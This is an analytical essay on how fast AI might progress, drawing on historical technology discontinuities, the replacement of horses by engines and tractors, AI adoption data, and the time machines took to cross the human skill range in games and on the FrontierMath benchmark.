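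### How common are jumps?

Grace reports results for 37 trends, though AI Impacts' summary tables list 38. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and "robust", meaning that they clearly departed from an established trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser (structure height)
- the *Great Eastern* (ship size)
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (message speed)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (crossing speed)
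- the George Washington Bridge (bridge span)
- the first nuclear weapons (explosive power for a given weight)
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece (altitude)
- the first intercontinental missile (military delivery speed)
- a ceramic superconductor (operating temperature)

About a third of the trends contained at least one of these jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 jumps of at least ten years, including the smaller and less certain ones. These came from 63 events. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in an average trend, so most progress came in smaller steps or less clear jumps. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years.

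The share of trends with jumps is probably too high to apply to technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. Many of the roughly 90 suggestions it collected came from people it had asked for examples of sudden progress. Grace treats the resulting share as an upper bound at best. Four of the ten events also involve crossing the Atlantic, where a new kind of machine or cable had to span the whole ocean before its speed counted.

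Sparse early data can create jumps too. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in crossing speed because his first was so much slower. AI Impacts attributes the difference partly to experience and to his knowing where he was going the second time, and did not count the jump as robust. That decision and the choice of where each trend began were a researcher's judgement, although Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

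The shape of the earlier trend can matter even more than it did for the 1919 flight. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But those warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing along it, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build one bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

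The number of jumps in the land speed record depends on whether the history is treated as one trend or several. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no record more than ten years ahead of a single straight-line trend, but four that were 12 to 25 years ahead when the history is divided into several periods. The rules also affected when a speed counted as a record. Craig Breedlove drove a jet-powered car at 407 mph in 1963, but officials initially refused to recognise the record, partly because the engine did not drive the wheels. They began accepting such cars in December 1964.

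Jumps may be less common where many people are trying to improve the same thing. Shipping companies competed hard for the Atlantic record before the First World War, and liners got faster in small steps. After aircraft took over, fewer people seem to have aimed at the record, and jumps became more frequent. AI Impacts considers this weak evidence because the technology also changed, but the pattern fits Christiano's view that large gains are unusual in crowded fields.

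In late 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, might prove Christiano wrong. It seemed to need about a quarter as much play as the best earlier method people compared it with. Christiano guessed that progress in the two previous years had been about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not extraordinary. Yudkowsky agreed that fourfold over two years was normal and later conceded the point, though both thought the exact size of the gain was uncertain.

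### The cheetah argument

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky used running speed to argue that AI could overtake people with little warning. He compared general intelligence to a product that brains make, which is of little use for some tasks until there is a lot of it. Even a thousand years ago, humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth. They had to become intelligent enough to build powerful machines before they could travel faster than a cheetah.

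He argued that an investor interested only in running would have put money into better cheetahs and perhaps tried to copy falcons, but would have had no reason to copy humans. By the time humans could outrun cheetahs in vehicles, they already dominated the planet. Investors in AI might make the same mistake by funding specialised robots and overlooking a more general system because it still performed poorly as a robot.

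Christiano asked what each part of the comparison stood for. They agreed that natural selection on cheetahs was like engineers improving robots, while natural selection on human ancestors was like researchers building a series of increasingly general AIs. One of these AIs would eventually make better robots, just as humans eventually built cars.

Christiano objected that AI can help with research before it becomes an excellent robot. An early, mediocre general AI could take over some of the work of designing robots or building AI. Early humans didn't help natural selection design better cheetahs or better humans, so the evolutionary story has no counterpart to this stage. He thought most of the disagreement was about this stage.

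Yudkowsky replied that if AI could replace people at designing robots, the world would have ended or be close to ending. He was more interested in when general AIs would become profitable robots, because profits attract the investment that Christiano's view relies on. Christiano said profitable robots would be enough to attract investment but weren't necessary, because an AI that sped up research would already be extremely valuable.

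Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore expect different amounts of warning. Yudkowsky said that if AI followed the path of human evolution, a general AI would become able to build more profitable robots about an hour before it could take over the world, though he did not consider an hour the most likely gap. His view allows for the decisive line of research attracting little money or attention until very late. Christiano expected AI to begin automating research years before the most dramatic changes, with heavy investment throughout. He said that a major AI application based on a clever idea from a neglected field would count seriously against his view.

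Yudkowsky is right that speed was a poor guide to human intelligence for most of human history. But intelligence helped people travel faster long before they had engines. People rode horses for thousands of years and bred some for speed, and the fastest quarter horses are now nearly as fast as a cheetah over a short sprint. Anyone trying to predict which species would travel fastest, rather than run fastest, would have had good reason to notice humans in the Bronze Age.

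People also had more warning than Yudkowsky's story suggests. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before one could outrun a horse, so people had reasons to pay for better engines long before engines were fast. Anyone watching machine speeds then had 25 years of warning between Trevithick's locomotive and *Rocket*, which matched the speed of a galloping horse.

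This fits Christiano's expectation that a mediocre version of a technology will be useful before a great one arrives. But we can infer little from it about how much warning we will have with AI, because AI, unlike engines, may help design its successors.

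## How engines replaced horses

Locomotives matched the speed of a galloping horse in 1829, but the number of horses and mules on American farms kept growing until 1918. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, treats this delay as a warning about AI in *Horses* (December 2025). He says engines appeared in 1700 and then improved by about 20 per cent every decade for 200 years. For the first 120 of those years, horses "didn't notice at all". Between 1930 and 1950, 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones hopes people will get the two decades that horses got, but he expects much less time.

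The essay began as a five-minute talk, which excuses some rounding. But its argument depends on the dates and percentages, and some of them are wrong.

### Checking the figures

The usual measure of an engine is its efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that it turns into useful work. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was 0.5 per cent efficient, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. By the 1920s the best steam plants reached about 31 per cent. That is a 62-fold gain in a little over two centuries, or 21 to 22 per cent a decade, so Jones's average is about right.

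Progress was less steady than he suggests. In the 1770s the engineer John Smeaton found that one of James Watt's engines burned 8.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, half as much as Smeaton's best Newcomen engine (Merchants and Mechanics, *The Steam Engine*, 2018). At 20 per cent a decade, that doubling in efficiency would have taken 38 years. Yet a typical ocean steamship of the 1860s still burned five pounds per horsepower-hour (Technics History, *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, 2023), though the best pumping engines on land did much better by then.

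Efficiency is also a poor guide to when an engine can replace a horse. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam added little to British economic growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. Horses were finally replaced by a different kind of engine, the internal combustion engine, which first powered cars in the 1880s. Jones's 200 years of progress therefore cover two technologies, and the second took only a few decades to replace horses on the roads.

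The best figures on horses are in Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), a study of how tractors spread through American farming. The last figure in the right-hand column comes from Nakicenovic's *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (1986).

| Year | Animal power on farms (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of farm power | Farms with a tractor | Horses and mules off farms (millions) |
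|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.5 | – | – | 3.45 |
| 1920 | 21.0 | 11% | 4% | 2.13 |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 40% | 14% | 0.3 |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 65% | 23% | – |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 88% | 47% | – |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 97% | 72% (1959) | – |

Animal power on farms fell by 53 per cent between 1930 and 1950, well short of 90 per cent. The number of farm horses and mules took from 1918 to 1960 to fall by about 89 per cent from its peak of 26.7 million.

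Part of the discrepancy may come from Jones's chart, which shows horses per person. The US population was growing, so horses per person fell faster than the number of horses. Even so, animal power per person fell by only about 62 per cent between 1930 and 1950. Jones also says that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had gone "not very long after". The 93 per cent figure matches the fall in farm horses and mules per person between 1920 and 1960, from about one for every four people to one for every 60.

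Jones is right that engines improved for a very long time before horse numbers fell, but he understates how long. The 120 years he describes end around 1820, and the number of American horses kept growing for another century. The decline on farms then took about twice as long as he says.

The decline away from farms came earlier and was closer to the sudden collapse he describes. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 2.13 million horses and mules off farms in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 82 per cent.

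### Why steady progress can cause a sudden switch

A buyer choosing between an engine and a horse compares what each would cost to do the same job. If the engine costs three times as much, making it 20 per cent better doesn't change the decision, because the horse is still cheaper. The buyer switches when an improvement brings the engine's cost below the horse's.

Suppose a farmer can get a year's ploughing from horses for $100. An engine that does the same work costs $300 at first, and every decade its cost falls by a factor of 1.2:

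| Years passed | Cost of engine | Cost of horses | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 | $100 | Horses |
| 20 | $208 | $100 | Horses |
| 40 | $145 | $100 | Horses |
| 60 | $100.47 | $100 | Horses |
| 70 | $84 | $100 | Engine |

If all farmers faced these costs, they would all switch in the same year, after six decades in which the engine's progress had no effect on them. But real buyers differ. If horses cost some farmers $150 for the same work and others only $60, the first would switch after 38 years and the last after 88. The time between the first switch and the last is:

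years = 10 × ln(highest horse cost / lowest horse cost) / ln 1.2

With these numbers, all the farmers would take 50 years to switch. If the engine's cost instead halved every year, they would all switch within about 16 months. Steady progress therefore produces a sudden switch only if buyers are very alike or progress is fast compared with the differences between them. American farms differed a lot, and engines improved slowly.

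A farmer can use the same comparison to decide whether to keep a horse they already own. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer has three acres to plough each day and can hire out any spare capacity for haulage. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time to haul 30 ton-miles after ploughing the other two. Without the horse, the tractor can haul only 20, so the horse adds 10 ton-miles of haulage a day. If haulage pays 5 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it, even though it ploughs as well as it did before.

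### How canals and railways created work for horses

Before engines replaced horses, canals made transport cheaper, and people moved so many more goods that demand for horses held steady or grew. Some observers had expected canals to reduce the number of horses, because a horse towing a canal boat can move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart.

Railways destroyed some horse businesses. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did by 1833. But passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines that could do one of the horse's jobs made horses more useful in others, until engines could do nearly all of them.

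Neither the Liverpool coaches nor the total number of horses was enough on its own to predict when engines would replace working horses. A forecast based only on the coaches would have been about 80 years too early, and the total number of horses still showed no sign of decline in 1900.

### How cars replaced horses on the road

Nakicenovic tested whether the switch to cars followed a logistic curve, the S-shape common in the spread of new technologies. If f is the new technology's share of the market and t is the year, then:

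f / (1 − f) = exp(a + bt)

The left side is the ratio of the new technology to the old. This ratio grows by a constant percentage each year, so the new technology's share rises slowly at first, rises fastest around one half and then levels off. The constant a sets the date of the switch and b sets its speed.

Cars made up 1 per cent of American road vehicles shortly after 1900 and 50 per cent in 1917, which implies that the ratio of cars to horses grew by about a third every year. At that rate, the cars' share would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about 15 years. By 1930 the country had 23 million cars and only 0.3 million non-farm horses and mules.

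These counts are rough because there were few good estimates of horse numbers, and Nakicenovic had to treat every horse as one vehicle, although many wagons needed two or more. Production figures gave a similar curve. Cars overtook buggies and carriages in 1914 and made up nearly all output by 1924.

A market share can also exaggerate replacement, because it rises as the number of cars grows even if no horses disappear. There were about 3.3 million horses and mules off farms in 1905. If all of them had still been working in 1930, cars would have made up 87 per cent of the total anyway. About nine-tenths of the horses had in fact gone by then, so cars did replace them, but the rise in market share also reflects growth in the number of vehicles.

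Bad roads delayed cars less than one might expect. Only 8 per cent of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, and the figure did not reach half until the 1940s, after cars had replaced horses. Fuel was not scarce either, since Americans were using oil on a large scale two decades before they built cars. Steamships took over much more slowly, growing from 1 per cent of American merchant tonnage in 1819 to more than 90 per cent only in the 1920s.

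### Why tractors took longer

Farm horses lasted longer mainly because early tractors could do only part of their work. The first petrol tractors were huge, good for ploughing but useless for weeding between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. In 1940, four-fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules.

Several inventions gradually eliminated the remaining jobs for horses on farms. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and the Farmall of 1924 was the first that could work among growing row crops. Rubber tyres, introduced by one manufacturer in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse.

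*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) distinguishes between a technology gaining more users and each user finding more uses for it. Both happened as engines replaced horses. Tractors spread quickly among farms whose work they could already do, but other farms didn't adopt them until more versatile designs were available.

Farm size mattered too, but less than historians had supposed. Olmstead and Rhode found that a 10 per cent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 per cent. Farmers who bought tractors then took on more land. Growth in farm size explains only about 8 per cent of the rise in the odds of ownership between 1920 and 1960. The fall in tractor and fuel prices relative to farm wages explains another 22 per cent. The rest came from changes over time that affected all regions, probably including better tractors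 and wider knowledge of them.

Olmstead and Rhode also argue that the tractor made horses cheaper. By 1925 the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse was less than half its 1915 level, and hay had become cheaper too. These lower prices slowed the switch to tractors, especially in the South. Some Californian tractor dealers shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to southern buyers.

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, disputes the importance of horse prices. In its model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of horses, tractors and labour every year, with no difficulty borrowing and no attachment to old habits. Given actual prices and wages, the model reproduced the spread of tractors well. Holding horse prices at their 1910 level made hardly any difference. Wages mattered much more, because farming with horses takes a lot of labour. Farm wages halved between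 1930 and 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s, when tractor sales took off. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall was much larger with tractor quality fixed.

This is good evidence that slow adoption can be sensible. Many farmers were right to wait in 1920, because tractors were still poor machines and labour was cheap. The evidence that nothing else slowed them down is weaker. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and they averaged prices over five years, which they admit partly stands in for the cost of adjusting. In the model, horses also disappear faster after 1940 than they did in reality. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally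 inspected slaughterhouses.

### The breeders noticed first

Horse numbers were a late sign of the change because horses live a long time, but breeders reacted much sooner. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of a working horse or mule rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

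From the mid-1920s, animals made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new farm power, except in the worst years of the Depression. Yet in 1930 they still supplied 60 per cent of all farm power. Much of the disappearance of horses that Jones dates to 1930–1950 was therefore an ageing herd dying off, one or two decades after breeders had decided to stop replacing it.

### Did early cars give any warning?

The cheetah argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano led to another dispute, in the comments, about cars. The essayist gwern thought horses proved Christiano wrong. Breeders had made horses at least a quarter faster since the mid-1800s, and anyone who based forecasts on that smooth progress would have failed to predict the car. An investor who bought shares in the best buggy-whip makers would have done badly.

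Christiano agreed that a faster-improving technology often overtakes a slower one. But he said the newcomer usually starts out worse, so people can watch it improve. He had the impression, which he admitted was closer to folklore than research, that there were lots of bad cars well before there were good ones. He thought AI would probably replace people in much the same way.

Another commenter replied that the bad cars made the surprise worse. Because they were bad, they attracted little money or attention and had no effect on horses for a long time, until they were suddenly good enough. Someone invested in horses could have looked at them and felt safe. Technologies that develop this way may be rare, but a few of them can matter more than all other technologies.

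The figures mostly support Christiano. The United States had four motor vehicles in use in 1895, 90 in 1897, 8,000 in 1900 and 458,500 in 1910. Between 1900 and 1910, the number doubled about every 20 months. People also took an interest in early cars. Flink's *Car Culture* argues that public expectations of the car always exceeded the industry's ability to build cheap, reliable ones. The commenter's description fits steam-powered road vehicles better, since they achieved little for a century after Cugnot's wagon.

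But the warning was visible only in the growth of motor vehicles. Their number rose about sixfold between 1905 and 1910, while the estimated number of horses off farms also rose slightly. In 1905 there were fewer than 80,000 motor vehicles, about one for every 40 of those horses. A buggy maker who looked only at that ratio would have seen little to worry about, but car production overtook buggy production nine years later.

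How long such a warning lasts depends on the growth rate. For a new technology to go from 1 to 50 per cent of a market, its ratio to the old one has to double between six and seven times. Cars took about 16 years to do this. If the ratio of AI to human workers in some job doubled every six months, AI would take a little over three years.

### How far diffusion limits AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the general argument for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people and organisations can change how they work. One of their examples is factory electrification. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings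 and working methods around electricity, which took decades.

They also point out that many people can use a product without using it much, which is Gross's distinction between users and uses. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Business adoption has nevertheless been quick by historical standards. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. The share of farms with a tractor took about seven years, from 1920 to around 1927, to make the same climb. If AI stayed on a logistic curve through those two points, it would go from 10 to 90 per cent of firms in about eight years. Manuelli and Seshadri collect comparable times for several older technologies:

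| Technology | Years from 10 to 90 per cent adoption |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 4–12 |
| AI in US firms, if the 2023–2025 trend continues | about 8 |
| Cars replacing horses off farms | about 15 |
| Average of 21 innovations | 15 |
| Most of 265 innovations | 15–30 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| Tractors, by share of farm power | about 30 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 |

Two data points are weak evidence for an adoption curve, and a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work. Fast early adoption can also stall, as it did for tractors during the Depression. Still, the early figures put AI near the fast end of the historical range, and they don't support the idea that AI adoption must take 30 years because tractor adoption did.

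Jones's own job shows how quickly people can adopt a new technology when there are few obstacles. In 2024 he and other experienced staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. In December Anthropic's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. As with canals, a cheaper service greatly increased demand, but this time Claude did the additional work.

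This is one task at a company that builds AI, with staff who are unusually willing to use it, so other workplaces will probably adopt AI more slowly. But several things that delayed tractors hardly applied. Nobody had to wait for a herd to grow old or for a factory to build a machine for each user, and an improved model could reach every employee at once. AI does share the early tractors' lack of versatility, which also delayed adoption. If an AI can do most of a job but not all of it, the employer still needs a person for the rest, just as farmers with early tractors still needed horses. When a later model can do the rest, the employer may suddenly stop needing the person.

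Slow adoption by hospitals, schools and law firms would hold back world output, so it could delay a takeoff as Christiano measures it. It would delay a takeoff much less as Bostrom measures it, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else adopts it.

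## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Machines have already crossed the human range on some tasks, so we can look up how long they took. This is more direct evidence of how fast AI might cross it than brains and engines can provide. If Yudkowsky is right that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence, machines should get from beginner to champion soon after they can do a task at all, but if they improve the way locomotives did, they should need a couple of decades or more.

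The older record, mostly from games, fits the history of locomotives better. Machines have mastered the tests of 2025 and 2026 much faster, though part of that speed comes from how people score the tests.

### Six older crossings

In 2020, AI Impacts dated when machines crossed the human range on five tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used the same template for limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

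| Task | Lower milestone | Upper milestone | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | 33–38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| Limit poker | Above average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | about 20 |
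| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data, because players have Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which a given difference in points always implies the same expected score. Beginners rate about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at 49 years, from 1957, when a program apparently played at about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902. The starting figure comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end date is debatable too, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One match doesn't prove a higher rating, but counting it as the end of the crossing would shorten the time to 40 years.

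For most of the other games, the dates depend on matches. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley. Chinook took the title without winning a game, because Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws.

The date when Go programs finished crossing the human range has to be calculated. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version could win 89 games out of 100 against the May version. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the newer one would have won more than half. The date when programs entered the human range is much less certain. Grace could establish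 only that they had passed human beginners by 1987.

In StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, the crossing is measured to a point below the champion. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished around 13th in that year's world circuit. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. In an earlier article, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thought they were mostly right. The poker date, by contrast, is too late, because it marks the arrival of a program that nobody could beat. A program that the University of Alberta developed in 2007 had already beaten a team of professionals, and the crossing to that point took about ten years.

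ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph, differs from the other tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set its lower threshold at 81 per cent, the median accuracy of five people, some of them friends of the researchers. Each had five guesses per picture. The upper threshold, 94.9 per cent, came from one person who had practised and learned many of the categories. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 94.9 per cent as *average* human performance, and counts machines as superhuman only from 2017, when they made half as many errors as that person.

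In chess, draughts and StarCraft, machines spent at most ten years below the level of a human beginner and then decades above it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the human range is narrow. But people invented these games for people, so a beginner is close to the bottom of the scale by design. In object recognition, by contrast, which every sighted person has practised since birth, researchers worked for at least 14 years before machines matched an untrained person.

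### Steady ratings and sudden defeats

Jones, whose essay on horses also discusses chess, says computers gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90 per cent ten years later. We can check this with the Elo formula, where D is a player's lead in rating points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

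An expected score of 90 per cent requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1), or about 382 points. To go from 90 per cent to 10, the grandmaster has to fall from 382 points ahead to 382 behind, a swing of about 763. At 50 points a year that takes 15 years, half as long again as Jones says. In ten years the computer gains only 500 points, enough to cut the grandmaster's expected score from 81 per cent to 19. (An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so the share of outright wins would be lower.)

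His dates also look late. A straight line between the 1957 and 2006 ratings rises by 43 points a year and puts the best computer at about 2,650 in 2000. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would already have had an expected score of only 30 per cent against it. On the same line, that player's expected score fell from 90 per cent in about 1988 to 10 per cent in about 2005. The line is rough, partly because computers earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

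Jones is right about the shape, though. If machines gain 50 rating points a year, a human player who starts 1,000 points ahead can expect to score 99.7 per cent against them, and still 95 per cent ten years later. Over the next 20 years the figure falls to 5 per cent. Someone who followed only match results would see almost no change for a decade and then a steep fall, even though the machines' ratings rose at the same pace throughout.

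### Why labelling pictures took three years and chess took 49

Machines took 16 times as long to cross the human range at chess as on ImageNet, and much of the difference comes from the chess range being wider. Elo counts a tenfold improvement in the odds of winning as 400 points, and we can convert test scores in the same way, using the odds of a correct answer. The trained person's 94.9 per cent on ImageNet is then about 256 points better than the untrained median of 81 per cent, while Carlsen is about 2,080 points better than a beginner at chess. The comparison is crude because labelling photographs is not a contest between players, but it makes the chess range about eight times as wide. This is probably because some people train at chess from childhood, and nobody trains that long to label photographs. The rest of the difference comes from machines improving about half as fast at chess,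 in points per year, as on ImageNet.

Hardware explains some of the rest. Chess programmers started in the 1950s, when computers were very weak, and had to wait for better ones. Image recognition programs crossed the human range just as graphics chips became powerful enough to train deep neural networks. When people first seriously attempt a task after computing has become cheap, their program can cross much of the human range at once.

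*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) describes DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The smallest version ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and the largest on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Both used the same basic method, but the estimated rating rose from about 2,200 (amateur strength) to well over 3,000 (professional strength). Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had waited 10 or 20 years, hardware alone might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

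Effort varied just as much. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program, and most other Go teams were similarly small. If a crossing took decades because hardly anyone was working on it, it is weak evidence of how long one would take in a field that now receives enormous investment.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

When AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Yudkowsky treats the win as evidence that AI can improve very quickly. He says he didn't predict it and lost money betting that progress would be slower.

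Other people were less surprised. Brundage notes that Hiroshi Yamashita, extrapolating the trend in 2011, expected superhuman Go programs in four years, about one year off. But Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier programs, had thought it would take another decade. In the 2021 exchange *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman said he had bet on AlphaGo to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He based the bet on the earlier trend, how much more DeepMind was spending than anyone before it, how strong the program was against Fan Hui, and how DeepMind probably decided when the program was ready for a match.

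To measure the jump, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and that the version DeepMind published in October 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 11 years by AI Impacts' measure. Some of the gain came from running the program on more hardware, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in rating. After allowing for this, Christiano's best guess was a jump of about ten years, which just reaches AI Impacts' threshold for a "substantial" jump. The version that beat Lee was only slightly ahead of the trend.

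Christiano first gave the trend in stones, the handicap that a stronger Go player gives a weaker one. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen this unit with hindsight to make past progress look smooth, but the graph of the earlier trend dates from before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also said that going from a good amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap in any unit. That is true, and the extra spending accounts for some of it, though Brundage couldn't tell how much stronger AlphaGo would have been than its rivals on equal hardware.

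AlphaGo was a jump over earlier Go programs, but an observer who knew DeepMind's budget could have predicted much of it. Almost nobody had previously spent much money on the field. A company that already spends billions on its main models would find it much harder to increase its effort by as large a factor, which supports Christiano's view that jumps get rarer as a field grows. Someone may still find a better method in an area that the large companies neglect.

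### EfficientZero and the choice of unit

The argument over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games in about two hours, was mostly about units of measurement. Ye, Liu and colleagues reported a median score of 116 per cent of the human level in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. The previous best was about 41 per cent, according to the explainer *EfficientZero*. On this scale, one new program raised the best score from well below the human level to slightly above it.

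EfficientZero probably needed about a quarter as much play as MuZero, the DeepMind program it built on, to reach the same scores. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that this fourfold gain in efficiency was ordinary. Yudkowsky had first compared the total play each program used, 100,000 frames for EfficientZero and 200 million for MuZero, which suggested a gain of up to 2,000 times. That comparison overstated the gain because MuZero had used its additional play to reach higher scores.

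Christiano later added that DeepMind had published similar results almost immediately, and that DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about this measure before. Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano's view had predicted events better than his own. The concession was small because Yudkowsky's view had allowed for an ordinary result as well as a shocking one.

The date of the crossing also depends on the conditions of the comparison. Brundage reports that Atari programs were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and then far exceeded it. Those programs practised for much longer than a person would. EfficientZero and the people it was compared with had each played for about two hours, so machines passed humans at *learning* the games quickly about six years after they passed them at playing.

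### Research mathematics in fourteen months

More recent crossings look much faster. FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest part, Tier 4. Each spent several weeks on research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent, and Epoch thought AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. It also solved the only problem no AI had solved before.

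The table adds two intermediate scores from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last column gives each score in Elo-style points, where 50 per cent is zero.

| Model | Version of the test | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% | −512 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | −330 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | −85 |
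| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% | +275 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% | +386 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | +644 |

Part of the rise came from revisions to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 48 non-public problems and removed another 7. If none of those 19 could originally be answered correctly, the highest possible score was about 60 per cent. The true limit was probably higher, but the largest rise in the table, from 38 to 83 per cent, is between scores from before and after the revision.

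OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, which is another reason for caution. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the 20 problems that Epoch kept private and 25 per cent of the rest. The difference could be due to chance, and it is not evidence that access helped. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

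### Why percentages exaggerate speed

A percentage score can't go below 0 or above 100, so a test measures progress only within a limited range of ability. On the Elo-style scale, going from 5 to 95 per cent takes about 1,020 points, half the distance from a chess beginner to Carlsen. A model that improves steadily from far below that range will score close to zero for years, rise quickly and then level off near 100. Computers' results against the grandmaster followed the same pattern.

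Test designers make the effect stronger by writing questions that current models fail, then moving on to harder ones when models pass. Tier 4 exists because models had started to do well on the three easier tiers. A new test therefore tends to start just above what the best models can do, where a rapid rise is most likely to come next.

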